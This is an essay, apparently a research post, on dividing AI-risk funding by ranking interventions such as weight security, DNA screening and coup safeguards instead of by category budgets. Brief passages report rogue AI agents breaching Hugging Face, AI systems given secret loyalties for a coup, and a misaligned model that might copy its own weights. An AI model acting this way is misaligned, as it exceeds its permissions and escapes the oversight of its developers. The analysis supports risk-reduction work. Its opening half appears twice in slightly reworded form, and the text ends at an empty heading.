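# Funding AI risk reduction by the marginal value of interventions instead of by category budgets

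## Why does dividing a budget by risk category depend on how the categories are drawn?

Advanced AI could cause several kinds of catastrophe, and many of the philanthropists and governments that fund work to prevent them begin by sorting the risks into categories. Three categories are common: misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions; misuse, where a person uses an AI system to cause harm; and power concentration, where a few people use AI to gain control over everyone else. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists all three as separate problems and calls misalignment risk "loss of control". A funder can give each category a sum of money and then look for good projects within it. But if the same risks were sorted differently, a funder following the same rule would divide the money differently.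 Critics of this practice want funders to compare projects directly.

### The categories and their borders

*Risk Areas*, a web summary of a report on the safety of advanced AI, defines misalignment as an AI system doing things that it knows its developer did not intend. A probable example is the 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls the agents "rogue" and reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant, investigated them. But if the agents did harm without realizing it, the breach would belong to a different category in *Risk Areas*, "mistakes".

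Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a virus more contagious is misusing it, whether or not the chatbot complies. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* describes a government-backed survey of AI risks that also counts criminal use as misuse, so ordinary fraud would belong in this category too.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. In one of its examples, a military coup, an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to its own leaders, the army deploys those systems, and the leaders later use them to seize the government. The AI did what the leaders wanted, so from their point of view nothing went wrong with it.

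That coup also involves people instructing AI systems to cause harm, so on a broad reading it counts as misuse. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI systems take power could equally let the humans who control AI systems take it. The boundaries between the categories are therefore unclear even before anyone assigns budgets to them.

An *intervention* is a project or programme that money can buy more of, such as securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) against theft. A *scenario* is one of a set of mutually exclusive descriptions of how the future might go. A *carving* is a way of sorting risks into categories. A *category budget* is money that a funder reserves for one category of risk before comparing interventions across categories.

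The word "before" matters in that last definition because sorting grants into categories after they have been decided doesn't affect who gets the money. For example, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation, had already allocated that year into about $29 million for AI, about $2.5 million for biosecurity and the rest for other causes. Sorting the same grants by country instead would not have changed the amount any grantee received.

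### Equal shares

Suppose a funder divides $30 million equally among misalignment, misuse and power concentration, giving each $10 million. A colleague then points out that biological misuse and cyber misuse call for different experts, and splits misuse into two categories. Each of the four categories now gets $7.5 million. Misuse as a whole has gone from a third of the budget to half, or $15 million, while misalignment and power concentration have each lost $2.5 million, even though nobody has learned anything new about either kind of misuse.

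The effect grows with each further split. If the funder leaves the other two categories alone and splits misuse into *k* parts, misuse gets *k*/(*k* + 2) of the money, which is 60% with three parts and 80% with eight. Anyone who wants more money for a risk therefore has a reason to find distinctions within it, and those distinctions can all be real.

Published carvings differ by about this much. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several from earlier literature, most with three or four headings. Another comes from Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*: the Super Intelligence Force, a new US body, used its first meeting to commission a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control. None of these lists is a budget. But a funder could borrow any of them, and with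 equal shares the result would look like this:

| Carving | Share for misuse | Share for power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment; misuse; power concentration | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Misalignment; biological misuse; cyber misuse; power concentration | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | 1/4 | No share of its own |
| Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | 1/3 | No share of its own |
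| Cybersecurity; biosecurity; model control | Up to 2/3 | No share of its own |
| Misalignment; single point of failure; overreliance | No share of its own | No share of its own |

The share is "up to" two thirds because a rogue agent that hacks a company is also a cybersecurity problem. Power concentration would get little money in most rows. A funder could presumably include it under "structural" or "systemic" risks, but it would have to share that budget with every other risk in the category.

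The level at which the funder divides the budget also matters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts named power centralization among the five most severe harms to expect over the next five years, alongside a single entry that covers both weapons and cyberattacks. In MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, power centralization is entry 6.1 under a broad heading for socioeconomic and environmental risks. Dividing the budget equally among the headings would give power centralization a quite different sum from dividing it equally among the entries.

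The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant round roughly illustrates how drawing categories differently can change the share of money a concern receives. The fund set up a main track of $10–20 million and two smaller ones, Freedom and Fairness, of $2–4 million each. The descriptions of both smaller tracks mention concentrated power. Freedom is against concentrations of authority, and Fairness warns of wealth and power gathering in the hands of a privileged few. Together they hold about 29% of the money in the three tracks. If the fund had written one track for both concerns, at the size of either, that track would have held about 17%. The reason for the split is unrelated to the size of the risks. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that left and right tend to champion different values, so a consensus process can under-represent both. Evaluators in every track can consider every eligible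 application, so the choice of categories matters less here than it would for a funder with strictly separate budgets.

### Shares in proportion to risk

The obvious fix is to fund categories in proportion to their estimated risk instead of equally. If category *i* has a probability *r<sub>i</sub>* of causing a catastrophe, its share is *r<sub>i</sub>* divided by the sum of all the *r*'s. With invented probabilities of 9% for misalignment, 6% for misuse and 3% for power concentration, a $30 million budget is divided into $15 million, $10 million and $5 million. If misuse is then split into a biological part at 4% and a cyber part at 2%, the parts get about $6.7 million and $3.3 million, which still adds up to $10 million. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add, so the split changes neither the total probability for misuse nor the total across all categories.

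This solves the simple problem if the funder counts each risk once and keeps the estimates fixed. Keeping them fixed may be difficult, since psychologists have found that people's estimates can change with how the risks are grouped. Counting each risk once is also difficult. Suppose one of the three percentage points for power concentration comes from the risk of a company-led coup, and the team estimating misuse also counts it. The misuse estimate then rises to 7%, the apparent total to 19%, and the misuse budget to about $11.1 million.

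Published estimates can also be conditional. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. The second assumption means that misalignment has already been solved, so a funder can't directly compare the 23% with an unconditional estimate for misalignment. A funder who thinks there is a 60% chance that both assumptions hold would first have to reduce the 23% to about 14%.

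Even if the funder gets all of this right, the shares don't show what the money can achieve. A risk may be large because nobody knows how to reduce it, or because the useful projects already have all the money they can use. A smaller risk may have a cheap and effective countermeasure that nobody has paid for. The size of a risk limits how much reduction money can buy, but it is a poor guide to how much the next million dollars would buy.

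Funders often adjust for how neglected or tractable a category is. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. It knew of a few dozen working on power concentration driven by AI. This difference seems to favour funding work on power concentration, where easy work may remain, but 80,000 Hours also says that so few people have tried anything that nobody knows yet what works.

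But the number of people counted as working on a risk also depends on how the categories are drawn. According to 80,000 Hours, promising measures against power concentration include security inside AI companies and alignment audits, which could catch an AI system trained to serve somebody's private interests. People already do such work under the heading of alignment. If they are counted towards power concentration, it looks less neglected, even though their work hasn't changed.

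amarcusdavis, in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy*, a post in a series on comparing causes, objects more generally to scoring categories this way. Global health receives billions of dollars a year, yet the charity evaluator GiveWell still considers the Against Malaria Foundation, one of the best-funded charities in its field, worth giving to. A crowded category can contain an intervention with room for more money. A category that seems hopeless on the whole can contain one policy change that is achievable this year, in one place. Neglectedness and tractability, on this view, are properties of interventions.

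### Rice's argument, and the reply

Issa Rice had a related doubt while trying to classify causes for a wiki about which causes deserve priority. Rice drew a graph of causes and their sub-causes, listed properties for sorting them, and ended up confused about what a "cause area" is supposed to be. Rice argued that a cause area can look big or small depending on how much of the world one includes in it. For example, improving animal welfare could be compared with research on the mathematical foundations of AI agents, with technical AI safety as a whole, or with all efforts to reduce existential risk. The mathematical research is the same in each comparison, but the cause it belongs to grows until it looks like one of the biggest.

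Rice went further and defined a cause area as any set of small units of action, such as one person working for one year. Under that definition, we could group the most valuable actions of all and call that set the most important cause. This is legitimate but useless, because we would first have to find out which actions belong in the set, and that was the whole task. Loose boundaries could also make for bad arguments. A critic might judge a cause by its weakest projects while a supporter judges it by its strongest and narrows the boundary whenever the critic attacks, though Rice was not sure that anyone actually argues this way. Rice also observed that as people learn more about a cause, they stop giving everything in it the same score and begin to tell its projects apart. The eventual goal is a list of tasks ranked by effectiveness, and at that point the causes might not matter.

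The main reply to Rice is that categories are only a first step, but a very useful one. Nobody can evaluate every possible task, and a newcomer who started by brainstorming tasks, with no view on the larger questions, would mostly come up with whatever people around them already talk about. Some facts also bear on many tasks at once. If good evidence showed that AI models give would-be bioterrorists no real help, a funder should lower its estimate of nearly every project against biological misuse together, instead of reaching the same conclusion grant by grant. Sometimes a funder can quickly drop a whole category because nothing would work, others will solve the problem anyway, or the problem is tiny.

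A category can be useful even if not all of its projects are good. If projects in one category are better on average than those in another, search time is probably better spent on the first, even though some of its projects are poor and some in the other are excellent.

Rice's argument doesn't refute this, and I don't think it needs to be read as trying to.

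## Why does dividing a budget by risk category depend on how the categories are drawn?

Advanced AI could cause several kinds of catastrophe, and philanthropists and governments fund work to make them less likely. Many of these funders start by sorting the risks into categories. Three are common: misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions; misuse, where a person uses an AI system to cause harm; and power concentration, where a few people use AI to gain control over everybody else. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists all three as separate problems, with misalignment risk under the name "loss of control". A funder can then give each category a sum of money and look for good projects within it. But if the same risks were sorted differently, the same funder following the same rule would divide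 the money differently. Critics of this practice want funders to compare individual projects instead.

### The categories and their borders

*Risk Areas*, a web summary of a report on the safety of advanced AI, defines misalignment as an AI system doing things that it knows its developer did not intend. A probable example is the 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls the agents "rogue" and reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant, investigated them. However, the breach fits the definition only if the agents knew that OpenAI did not intend their actions. If they did harm without realizing it, the breach belongs in a separate *Risk Areas* category, "mistakes".

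Misuse includes getting a chatbot's help to make a virus more contagious. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* describes a government-backed survey of AI risks that also counts criminal use as misuse, so ordinary fraud would belong in this category too.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. In one of its examples, a military coup, an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to its own leaders, the army deploys those systems, and the leaders later use them to seize the government. In this case, the AI works as the leaders intended.

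That coup is also misuse, broadly defined, because it involves people instructing AI systems to cause harm. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI systems take power could equally let the humans who control AI systems take it. The boundaries between the risk categories are therefore doubtful even before anyone uses them to divide a budget.

An *intervention* is a project or programme that money can buy more of, such as securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) against theft. *Scenarios* are mutually exclusive descriptions of how the future might go. A *carving* is a way of sorting risks into categories. A *category budget* is a sum that a funder reserves for one category of risk before comparing interventions across categories.

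The word "before" in that last definition excludes tallies made after the money has been allocated. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) is such a tally. It sorts the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic organisation, allocated that year: about $29 million for AI, about $2.5 million for biosecurity and the rest for various other causes. Sorting the same grants by country instead would not have changed how much any grantee received.

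### Equal shares

Suppose a funder has $30 million and gives misalignment, misuse and power concentration $10 million each. A colleague then reasonably points out that biological misuse and cyber misuse call for different experts, and splits misuse into two categories. Each of the four categories now gets $7.5 million. Although nobody has learned anything new about biological or cyber misuse, their combined funding has risen from $10 million to $15 million, half the budget, while misalignment and power concentration have each lost $2.5 million.

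Each further split increases the effect. If the funder leaves the other two categories alone and splits misuse into *k* parts, misuse gets *k*/(*k* + 2) of the money, which is 60% for three parts and 80% for eight. Anyone who wants more money for a risk therefore has a reason to find distinctions within it, and those distinctions can all be real.

Published carvings differ by about this much. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several from earlier literature, most with three or four headings. Another comes from Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*: the Super Intelligence Force, a new US body, used its first meeting to commission a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control. None of these lists is a budget, but a funder could borrow any of them. Here is what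 equal shares would do with four of them, below the two carvings from the $30 million example:

| Carving | Share for misuse | Share for power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment; misuse; power concentration | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Misalignment; biological misuse; cyber misuse; power concentration | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | 1/4 | No share of its own |
| Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | 1/3 | No share of its own |
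| Cybersecurity; biosecurity; model control | Up to 2/3 | No share of its own |
| Misalignment; single point of failure; overreliance | No share of its own | No share of its own |

The figure is "up to" two thirds because a rogue agent that hacks a company is also a cybersecurity problem. A funder could presumably put power concentration under "structural" or "systemic" risks, but power concentration would then have to share a budget with everything else in that category.

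A risk's funding also depends on whether the funder divides the budget among broad headings or among the entries under them. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts named power centralization among the five most severe harms to expect over the next five years, alongside a single entry that covers both weapons and cyberattacks. In MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, power centralization is item 6.1, one entry under a broad heading for socioeconomic and environmental risks. It could receive quite different sums depending on whether the funder gave equal shares to the headings or to the entries.

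For its 2026 grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a main track of $10–20 million and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, of $2–4 million each. The descriptions of both smaller tracks mention concentrated power, with Freedom set against concentrations of authority and Fairness against wealth and power gathering in the hands of a privileged few. Together they hold about 29% of the money in the three tracks. If the fund had covered both concerns with one track the size of either, that track would have held about 17%. The fund's reason for the split was unrelated to the size of the risks. *S-Process Tracks* explains that left and right tend to champion different values, so a search for bipartisan consensus can leave some of them under-represented. Evaluators in every track can consider every eligible application, so the way the tracks are drawn matters less than it would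 for a funder that restricted each budget to its own category.

### Shares in proportion to risk

The obvious fix is to fund categories in proportion to their estimated risk instead of equally. If category *i* has a probability *r*ᵢ of causing a catastrophe, its share is *r*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the *r*'s. Suppose the probabilities are 9% for misalignment, 6% for misuse and 3% for power concentration. A $30 million budget would then give them $15 million, $10 million and $5 million. If misuse is then split into a biological part at 4% and a cyber part at 2%, the parts get about $6.7 million and $3.3 million, still $10 million in total. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, so the split changes neither the total probability for misuse nor the total across all categories.

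This solves the simple problem, provided the funder counts each risk once and keeps the estimates fixed. People may not be able to keep them fixed, since psychologists have found that estimates can shift with the grouping. Counting each risk once is also harder than it sounds. Suppose that one of the three percentage points for power concentration comes from the company-led coup, and that the team estimating misuse includes it as well. Misuse then rises to 7%, the apparent total to 19%, and the misuse budget to about $11.1 million.

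Published estimates also come with conditions. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that misalignment has been solved, so AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. A funder therefore can't compare that 23% directly with an unconditional estimate for misalignment. A funder who thinks those assumptions have a 60% chance of holding would first have to multiply the 23% by 0.6, which gives about 14%.

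Even if the funder gets all of this right, the shares contain no information about what the money can achieve. A risk may be large because nobody knows how to reduce it, or because the useful projects already have all the money they can use. A smaller risk may have a cheap and effective countermeasure that nobody has funded. The size of a risk limits how much of it money can remove, but a funder can infer little from it about what the next million dollars would achieve.

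Some funders therefore adjust for how neglected or tractable a category is. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. The same organisation knew of a few dozen working on power concentration driven by AI. This difference seems to favour funding work on power concentration, where easy projects may remain, but 80,000 Hours also says that nobody knows yet what works because so few people have tried anything.

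How many people count as working on a risk also depends on how the categories are drawn. 80,000 Hours names alignment audits and information security inside AI companies among the promising measures against power concentration. The audits could catch an AI system that somebody has trained to serve their private interests. Both measures could also help against misalignment. If everyone who does this work counts towards power concentration, that risk looks less neglected, even though the same people are doing the same work.

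amarcusdavis, in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy*, a post in a series on comparing causes, objects more generally to scoring categories this way. Global health receives billions of dollars a year, yet the charity evaluator GiveWell still considers the Against Malaria Foundation, which already attracts a great deal of money, worth giving to. A category that seems hopeless on the whole can contain one policy change that is achievable right now, in one place. Neglectedness and tractability, on this view, are properties of interventions.

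### Rice's argument, and the reply

Issa Rice had a related doubt while trying to classify causes for a wiki about which causes deserve priority. After graphing causes and their sub-causes and listing properties by which to sort them, Rice was confused about what a "cause area" even is. Rice argued that a cause area can look big or small depending on how much one includes in it. For example, animal welfare could be compared with research on the mathematical foundations of AI agents, with technical AI safety as a whole, or with all efforts to reduce existential risk. The same mathematical research falls within all three, so the size of the cause it belongs to depends on which category one chooses.

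Rice also argued that if a cause area is any set of small units of action, such as one person working for one year, then we could group the most valuable actions of all, wherever they are, and call that set the most important cause. This is legitimate but useless, because we would first have to find out which actions are most valuable, which was the original task. Loose boundaries could also lead to bad arguments, in which a critic judges a cause by its weakest projects and a supporter judges it by its strongest, narrowing the boundary whenever the critic attacks, though Rice was not sure that anyone actually argues this way. Rice observed that as people learn more about a cause, they stop giving everything in it the same score and start to assess its projects separately. The eventual goal is a list of tasks ranked by effectiveness, and by then the causes might not matter.

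The main reply to Rice is that categories are only a first step, but a very useful one. Nobody can evaluate every possible task, and a newcomer who brainstormed tasks without a view on the larger questions would mostly come up with whatever people around them already talk about. Some facts also affect the value of many tasks at once. If good evidence showed that AI models give would-be bioterrorists no real help, a funder should lower its estimate of the value of nearly every project against biological misuse, without waiting to reassess each grant separately. Sometimes a funder can quickly drop a whole category because nothing would work, others will solve the problem anyway, or the problem is tiny.

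A category can be useful even if its projects vary in quality. If projects in one category are better on average than those in another, a funder with limited time probably does better to search the first category, even though some projects there are poor and some in the other are excellent.

This is compatible with Rice's view. Rice defends categories as places to look, and a funder can look in a category without assigning it a fixed sum. *Risk Areas*, for example, groups risks by the factors that call for different countermeasures. That seems a sensible way to organise a search, but it is no reason to give each of the four groups a quarter of the budget. How much harm fixed sums do depends on how far the curves overlap and how well the sums are chosen. If the curves overlap a lot, a funder can easily end up paying for a mediocre project in one category while a much better one in another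 goes unfunded.

When a proposal fits no category, amarcusdavis writes, a funder can ignore it, force it into an existing category where it may displace better-evaluated projects, or open a new category and take on the work of exploring it. None of these choices is a judgment of the proposal itself. Category budgets still require the funder to compare unlike things, because money given to one category is unavailable to the others, but the comparison happens earlier and with less scrutiny.

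The proposed remedy is to rank concrete interventions by marginal value, meaning the expected reduction in total risk, across all scenarios, from the next dollar spent on each. The funder pays for the top-ranked intervention until another overtakes it, regardless of how the risks are named. The ranking may still depend on how the risks are divided, because someone has to list the interventions and scenarios, and either list could reflect a particular division. It is also unclear what a funder should do if it is torn between worldviews (different sets of moral and empirical assumptions), if its estimates are badly wrong, or if its staff can't get through the applications without dividing them into categories.

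## How does ranking interventions by marginal value work?

A funder comparing a DNA-screening programme with a security upgrade at an AI company needs one measure that applies to both. The funder can use total risk, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens by any route.

### The formula

Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of scenario *s*, and let *r*(*s*) be the chance of catastrophe if that scenario happens. Total risk is the sum over all scenarios:

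*R* = Σ *p*(*s*) × *r*(*s*)

The marginal value of an intervention is the amount by which it lowers this sum, divided by its cost:

marginal value = (*R* without the intervention − *R* with it) ÷ cost

Suppose a funder is considering spending $1 million on weight security (protecting model weights from theft). The funder sorts possible futures by which danger becomes serious first, a takeover by misaligned AI systems or a coup by a few people. All the numbers in this example are invented.

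| First serious danger | *p*(*s*) | *r*(*s*) without the grant | Fall in *r*(*s*) with the grant, in percentage points | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10% | 50% | 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| Biological misuse | 4% | 40% | 0.005 | 2 in a million |
| Cyber misuse | 8% | 10% | 0.0025 | 2 in a million |
| Coup | 5% | 40% | 0.006 | 3 in a million |
| None of these | 73% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

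The grant lowers *R* from 9.4% to 9.3992%. If a *risk unit* is a reduction of one in a million in the probability of catastrophe, the grant buys eight risk units for $1 million. The largest entry in the last column is 3, so a funder who looked at one danger at a time would miss most of the value.

"Without the intervention" means the world if this funder kept its money. If the AI company would have bought the same protection anyway, the two values of *R* are equal and the grant is worth nothing, however good the protection is. An intervention can also change *p*(*s*). For example, a safeguard might discourage people from attempting a coup, which would make the coup scenario less likely and some other scenario more likely. The formula covers this case because it compares the whole sum with and without the intervention.

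The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A funder who thinks a coup is half as bad as human extinction can count it half as much, which would reduce the value of the weight-security grant from 8 to 6.5.

### Spending the budget one step at a time

The value of the next dollar usually falls as an intervention receives more money, so the funder has to update the ranking while spending. The procedure has four steps:

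1. Estimate what the next increment of money, say $1 million, would achieve in each intervention.
2. Fund the increment with the highest value per dollar.
3. Lower the estimate for that intervention's next increment, to allow for diminishing returns.
4. Repeat until the money runs out.

Suppose there are only two interventions and the funder spends $40 million in steps of $10 million. Weight security yields 8 risk units per $1 million in its first step, 5 in its second and 3 in its third. Alignment research yields 6, then 5.5, then 4. The funder pays for weight security first, then alignment research twice, then weight security again, and buys 245 units in total.

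A funder who judged by averages would have wrongly chosen weight security at the third step, because after one step each it had averaged 8 and alignment research 6. The next step of weight security was worth 5, while the next step of alignment research was worth 5.5. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, amarcusdavis makes the general point that the impact of the next dollar depends on how much funding an intervention already has, and that models of average cost-effectiveness miss this.

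Let *V*ᵢ(*x*) be the risk reduction from spending *x* on intervention *i*. The funder chooses the amounts *x*ᵢ to maximize the sum of the *V*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), with the amounts adding up to the budget. At the best split, the last dollar reduces risk equally in every funded intervention that can still absorb more, and it would not reduce risk more in any other intervention. With $10 million steps, these values match only roughly. The last step in alignment research reduced risk by 5.5 per $1 million, the last in weight security by 5, and the best remaining step would reduce it by 4, so the funder can't gain by moving a step.

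The procedure finds the best split if returns diminish and the effects of different interventions add up. But one intervention can often make another more or less useful, and returns don't always diminish from the first dollar. For example, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all of its computation inside a sealed boundary. Engineers would first need a specialised chip, an interface that leaks very little information, and protection against physical attack by a well-funded state. The physical protection alone could take 18 months to 4 years. The first $1 million might therefore not reduce risk at all, and a funder who allocated money in $1 million steps would never start the project. Such a funder should estimate the value of the whole project and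 divide it by the total cost.

The estimates in the first step are the hard part. Gekker and colleagues made rough estimates of a similar kind for AI security. Fourteen workshop participants scored possible priorities for importance, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. The team then calculated cost-effectiveness from each priority's importance, the effort it required and how much other people were already doing about it. Only two priorities were in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance but was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where a free library of security guidance ranked first.

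These scores are expert opinions about AI security in general, and nobody can convert them into risk units. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell services it recommends. Still, the small overlap is a reason to doubt that a funder could rank interventions well by importance alone.

### The case for judging interventions

The fullest recent case for judging interventions instead of categories is a series of posts by Marcus Davis, who writes as amarcusdavis. The series compares a funder who chooses a cause first to an apartment hunter who spends ten seconds setting filters for neighbourhood, price and size, then hours studying the results. If the apartment hunter filters for two bedrooms, a cheaper place with three never appears.

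amarcusdavis argues from an extreme case that even very different causes can be compared. Suppose one cause gives brief aesthetic pleasures to the richest people on earth, and another saves millions of farmed animals from a lifetime of suffering. Almost everybody would say that the second is better, so comparison between causes must be possible. Anyone who also accepts that projects within a cause can be ranked has little reason not to rank projects across causes.

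This argument counters the claim that interventions can't be compared, but it doesn't show that people can compare them well when their values are close. If two interventions are worth 5 and 6 units, a funder may have no reliable way to tell which is worth more.

Interventions against AI risks are at least easier to compare than the causes amarcusdavis has in mind. A donor choosing between malaria nets and better conditions for hens needs a view on how much a hen's suffering matters. A funder choosing between alignment research and DNA screening can measure both by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe, if it is willing to treat the catastrophes as comparable.

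Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the series, adds that donors fund specific interventions, such as bednets or lobbying for cage-free laws, rather than "global health" or "animal welfare" as a whole, and that returns diminish separately for each intervention. If a funder sets a category's budget from its average past results, the budget can go out of date as the best projects become fully funded. Rethink Priorities has found it hard to follow its own advice fully, and its model still scores whole funds because the organisation lacks the staff to assess a wide range of individual interventions.

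Ranking interventions by marginal value doesn't require every funder to consider every cause. amarcusdavis accepts that a funder can reasonably specialise because of the interventions available, because of its own strengths, or as a strategic bet. For example, a foundation staffed by biologists may be right to fund only biosecurity.

### An example with $90 million

Suppose a funder has $90 million to divide among five interventions. DNA screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Cyber defence means finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. Coup safeguards include audits that check AI systems for secret loyalties. The table gives invented values in risk units per $1 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value stays constant for the first $30 million spent on an intervention and then drops to zero.

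| Intervention | Takeover | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Alignment research | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| DNA screening | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Coup safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cyber defence | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A funder who ranks by the last column gives $30 million each to weight security, alignment research and DNA screening. This removes 30 × (8 + 6 + 5) = 570 risk units, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.057 percentage points. If the funder had more money, coup safeguards would come next.

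Now suppose the funder sets up three equal budgets of $30 million for misalignment, misuse and power concentration, each run by a manager who counts only effects within that category. The misalignment manager chooses alignment research, at 6 units, over weight security, at 1. The misuse manager, who counts both kinds of misuse, chooses DNA screening, at 5, over weight security, at 4. The power-concentration manager chooses coup safeguards, at 4, over weight security, at 3. Together they buy 30 × (6 + 5 + 4) = 450 units. Weight security gets nothing because it comes second in every category, even though it has the highest total in the table.

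If the funder splits misuse into biological and cyber misuse, each of the four managers gets $22.5 million. The new cyber manager chooses cyber defence at 3 over weight security at 2, and the other managers choose as before. The total is 22.5 × (6 + 5 + 3 + 4) = 405 units. The split moves $7.5 million each from alignment research, DNA screening and coup safeguards to cyber defence, the least valuable of the four funded interventions.

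The funder could tell its managers to count total effects while keeping the budgets separate. Each manager then needs to know which interventions belong to the category, and the funder files each one under a single heading. Four of the five are easy to file. Weight security could go under any of the three, and the choice matters:

| Method | What the funder pays for | Risk units |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by marginal value | Weight security, alignment research, DNA screening | 570 |
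| Three budgets, managers count their own category | Alignment research, DNA screening, coup safeguards | 450 |
| Four budgets, managers count their own category | Alignment research, DNA screening, cyber defence, coup safeguards | 405 |
| Three budgets, total effects, weight security under misalignment | Weight security, DNA screening, coup safeguards | 510 |
| Three budgets, total effects, weight security under misuse | Alignment research, weight security, coup safeguards | 540 |
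| Three budgets, total effects, weight security under power concentration | Alignment research, DNA screening, weight security | 570 |

Weight security gets the budget of whichever category the funder puts it in, so the choice of category determines which intervention it replaces. Under misalignment, it replaces alignment research, which is worth 6. Under power concentration, it replaces coup safeguards, which are worth only 4, and the funder happens to make the same three grants as in the ranking. That result depends on the $30 million budgets matching the $30 million caps and on the three best interventions being in different categories. With four budgets of $22.5 million, even the best choice of category, cyber misuse, gives 517.5 units.

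### Interventions that reduce several risks

Weight security is a *cross-cutting intervention*, meaning that it changes the risk in more than one category. The numbers in its row are invented, but there is some evidence that each should be above zero.

Stolen weights would make misuse easier. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Gekker and colleagues explain that someone who has the weights can remove this training with relatively few examples while keeping the model's full capabilities. The thief could then give copies to anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of openly published weights, potentially without any of the mitigations. Thieves also wouldn't have companies' reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

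The same theft could help people seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) notes that a thief with the weights is effectively in the position of the model's designers and can adapt a very powerful system to the thief's own aims.

The effect on takeover risk is less direct. Gekker and colleagues warn that a rival state could erase years of technological advantage by stealing weights, and that the theft could intensify the race between developers. A more intense race might leave less time for safety work. They also want researchers to study how an AI system might attack the computers that host it. Measures that stop a human thief from copying the weights might also stop a misaligned model from copying them.

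The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so a funder has to forecast how often thefts will happen and what the thieves will do. Costs also matter. According to the report, better security would probably need substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and securing supply chains and facilities would likely take years.

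The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues put two kinds of hardware for protecting weights in the top ten for importance, but neither in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The cost-effectiveness list includes background checks on staff with access to sensitive systems and specifications for mock attacks on AI companies by skilled testers, both of which could help prevent theft. If these experts are right, the cheap measures should rank above the hardware.

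Coup safeguards, too, may reduce more than one kind of risk. Commenters on *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing a report on the subject, discuss "helpful-only" models, which developers train to assist with any request and use internally. One suggestion is that companies could mostly do without these models, making one only when a safety test needs it and deleting the weights afterwards. This is meant to deny plotters inside the company a powerful tool, and it would also leave less for an outside thief to steal.

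Cyber defence can raise or lower the risk of a coup. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing. Those partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that these repairs make a coup harder, because plotters might otherwise disable digital infrastructure at a decisive moment. But limiting access also lets one private company decide who gets to defend themselves. The zero for coups in the cyber-defence row could therefore reflect two effects that cancel out, and a funder would need to estimate both.

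### Interventions that reduce one risk and raise another

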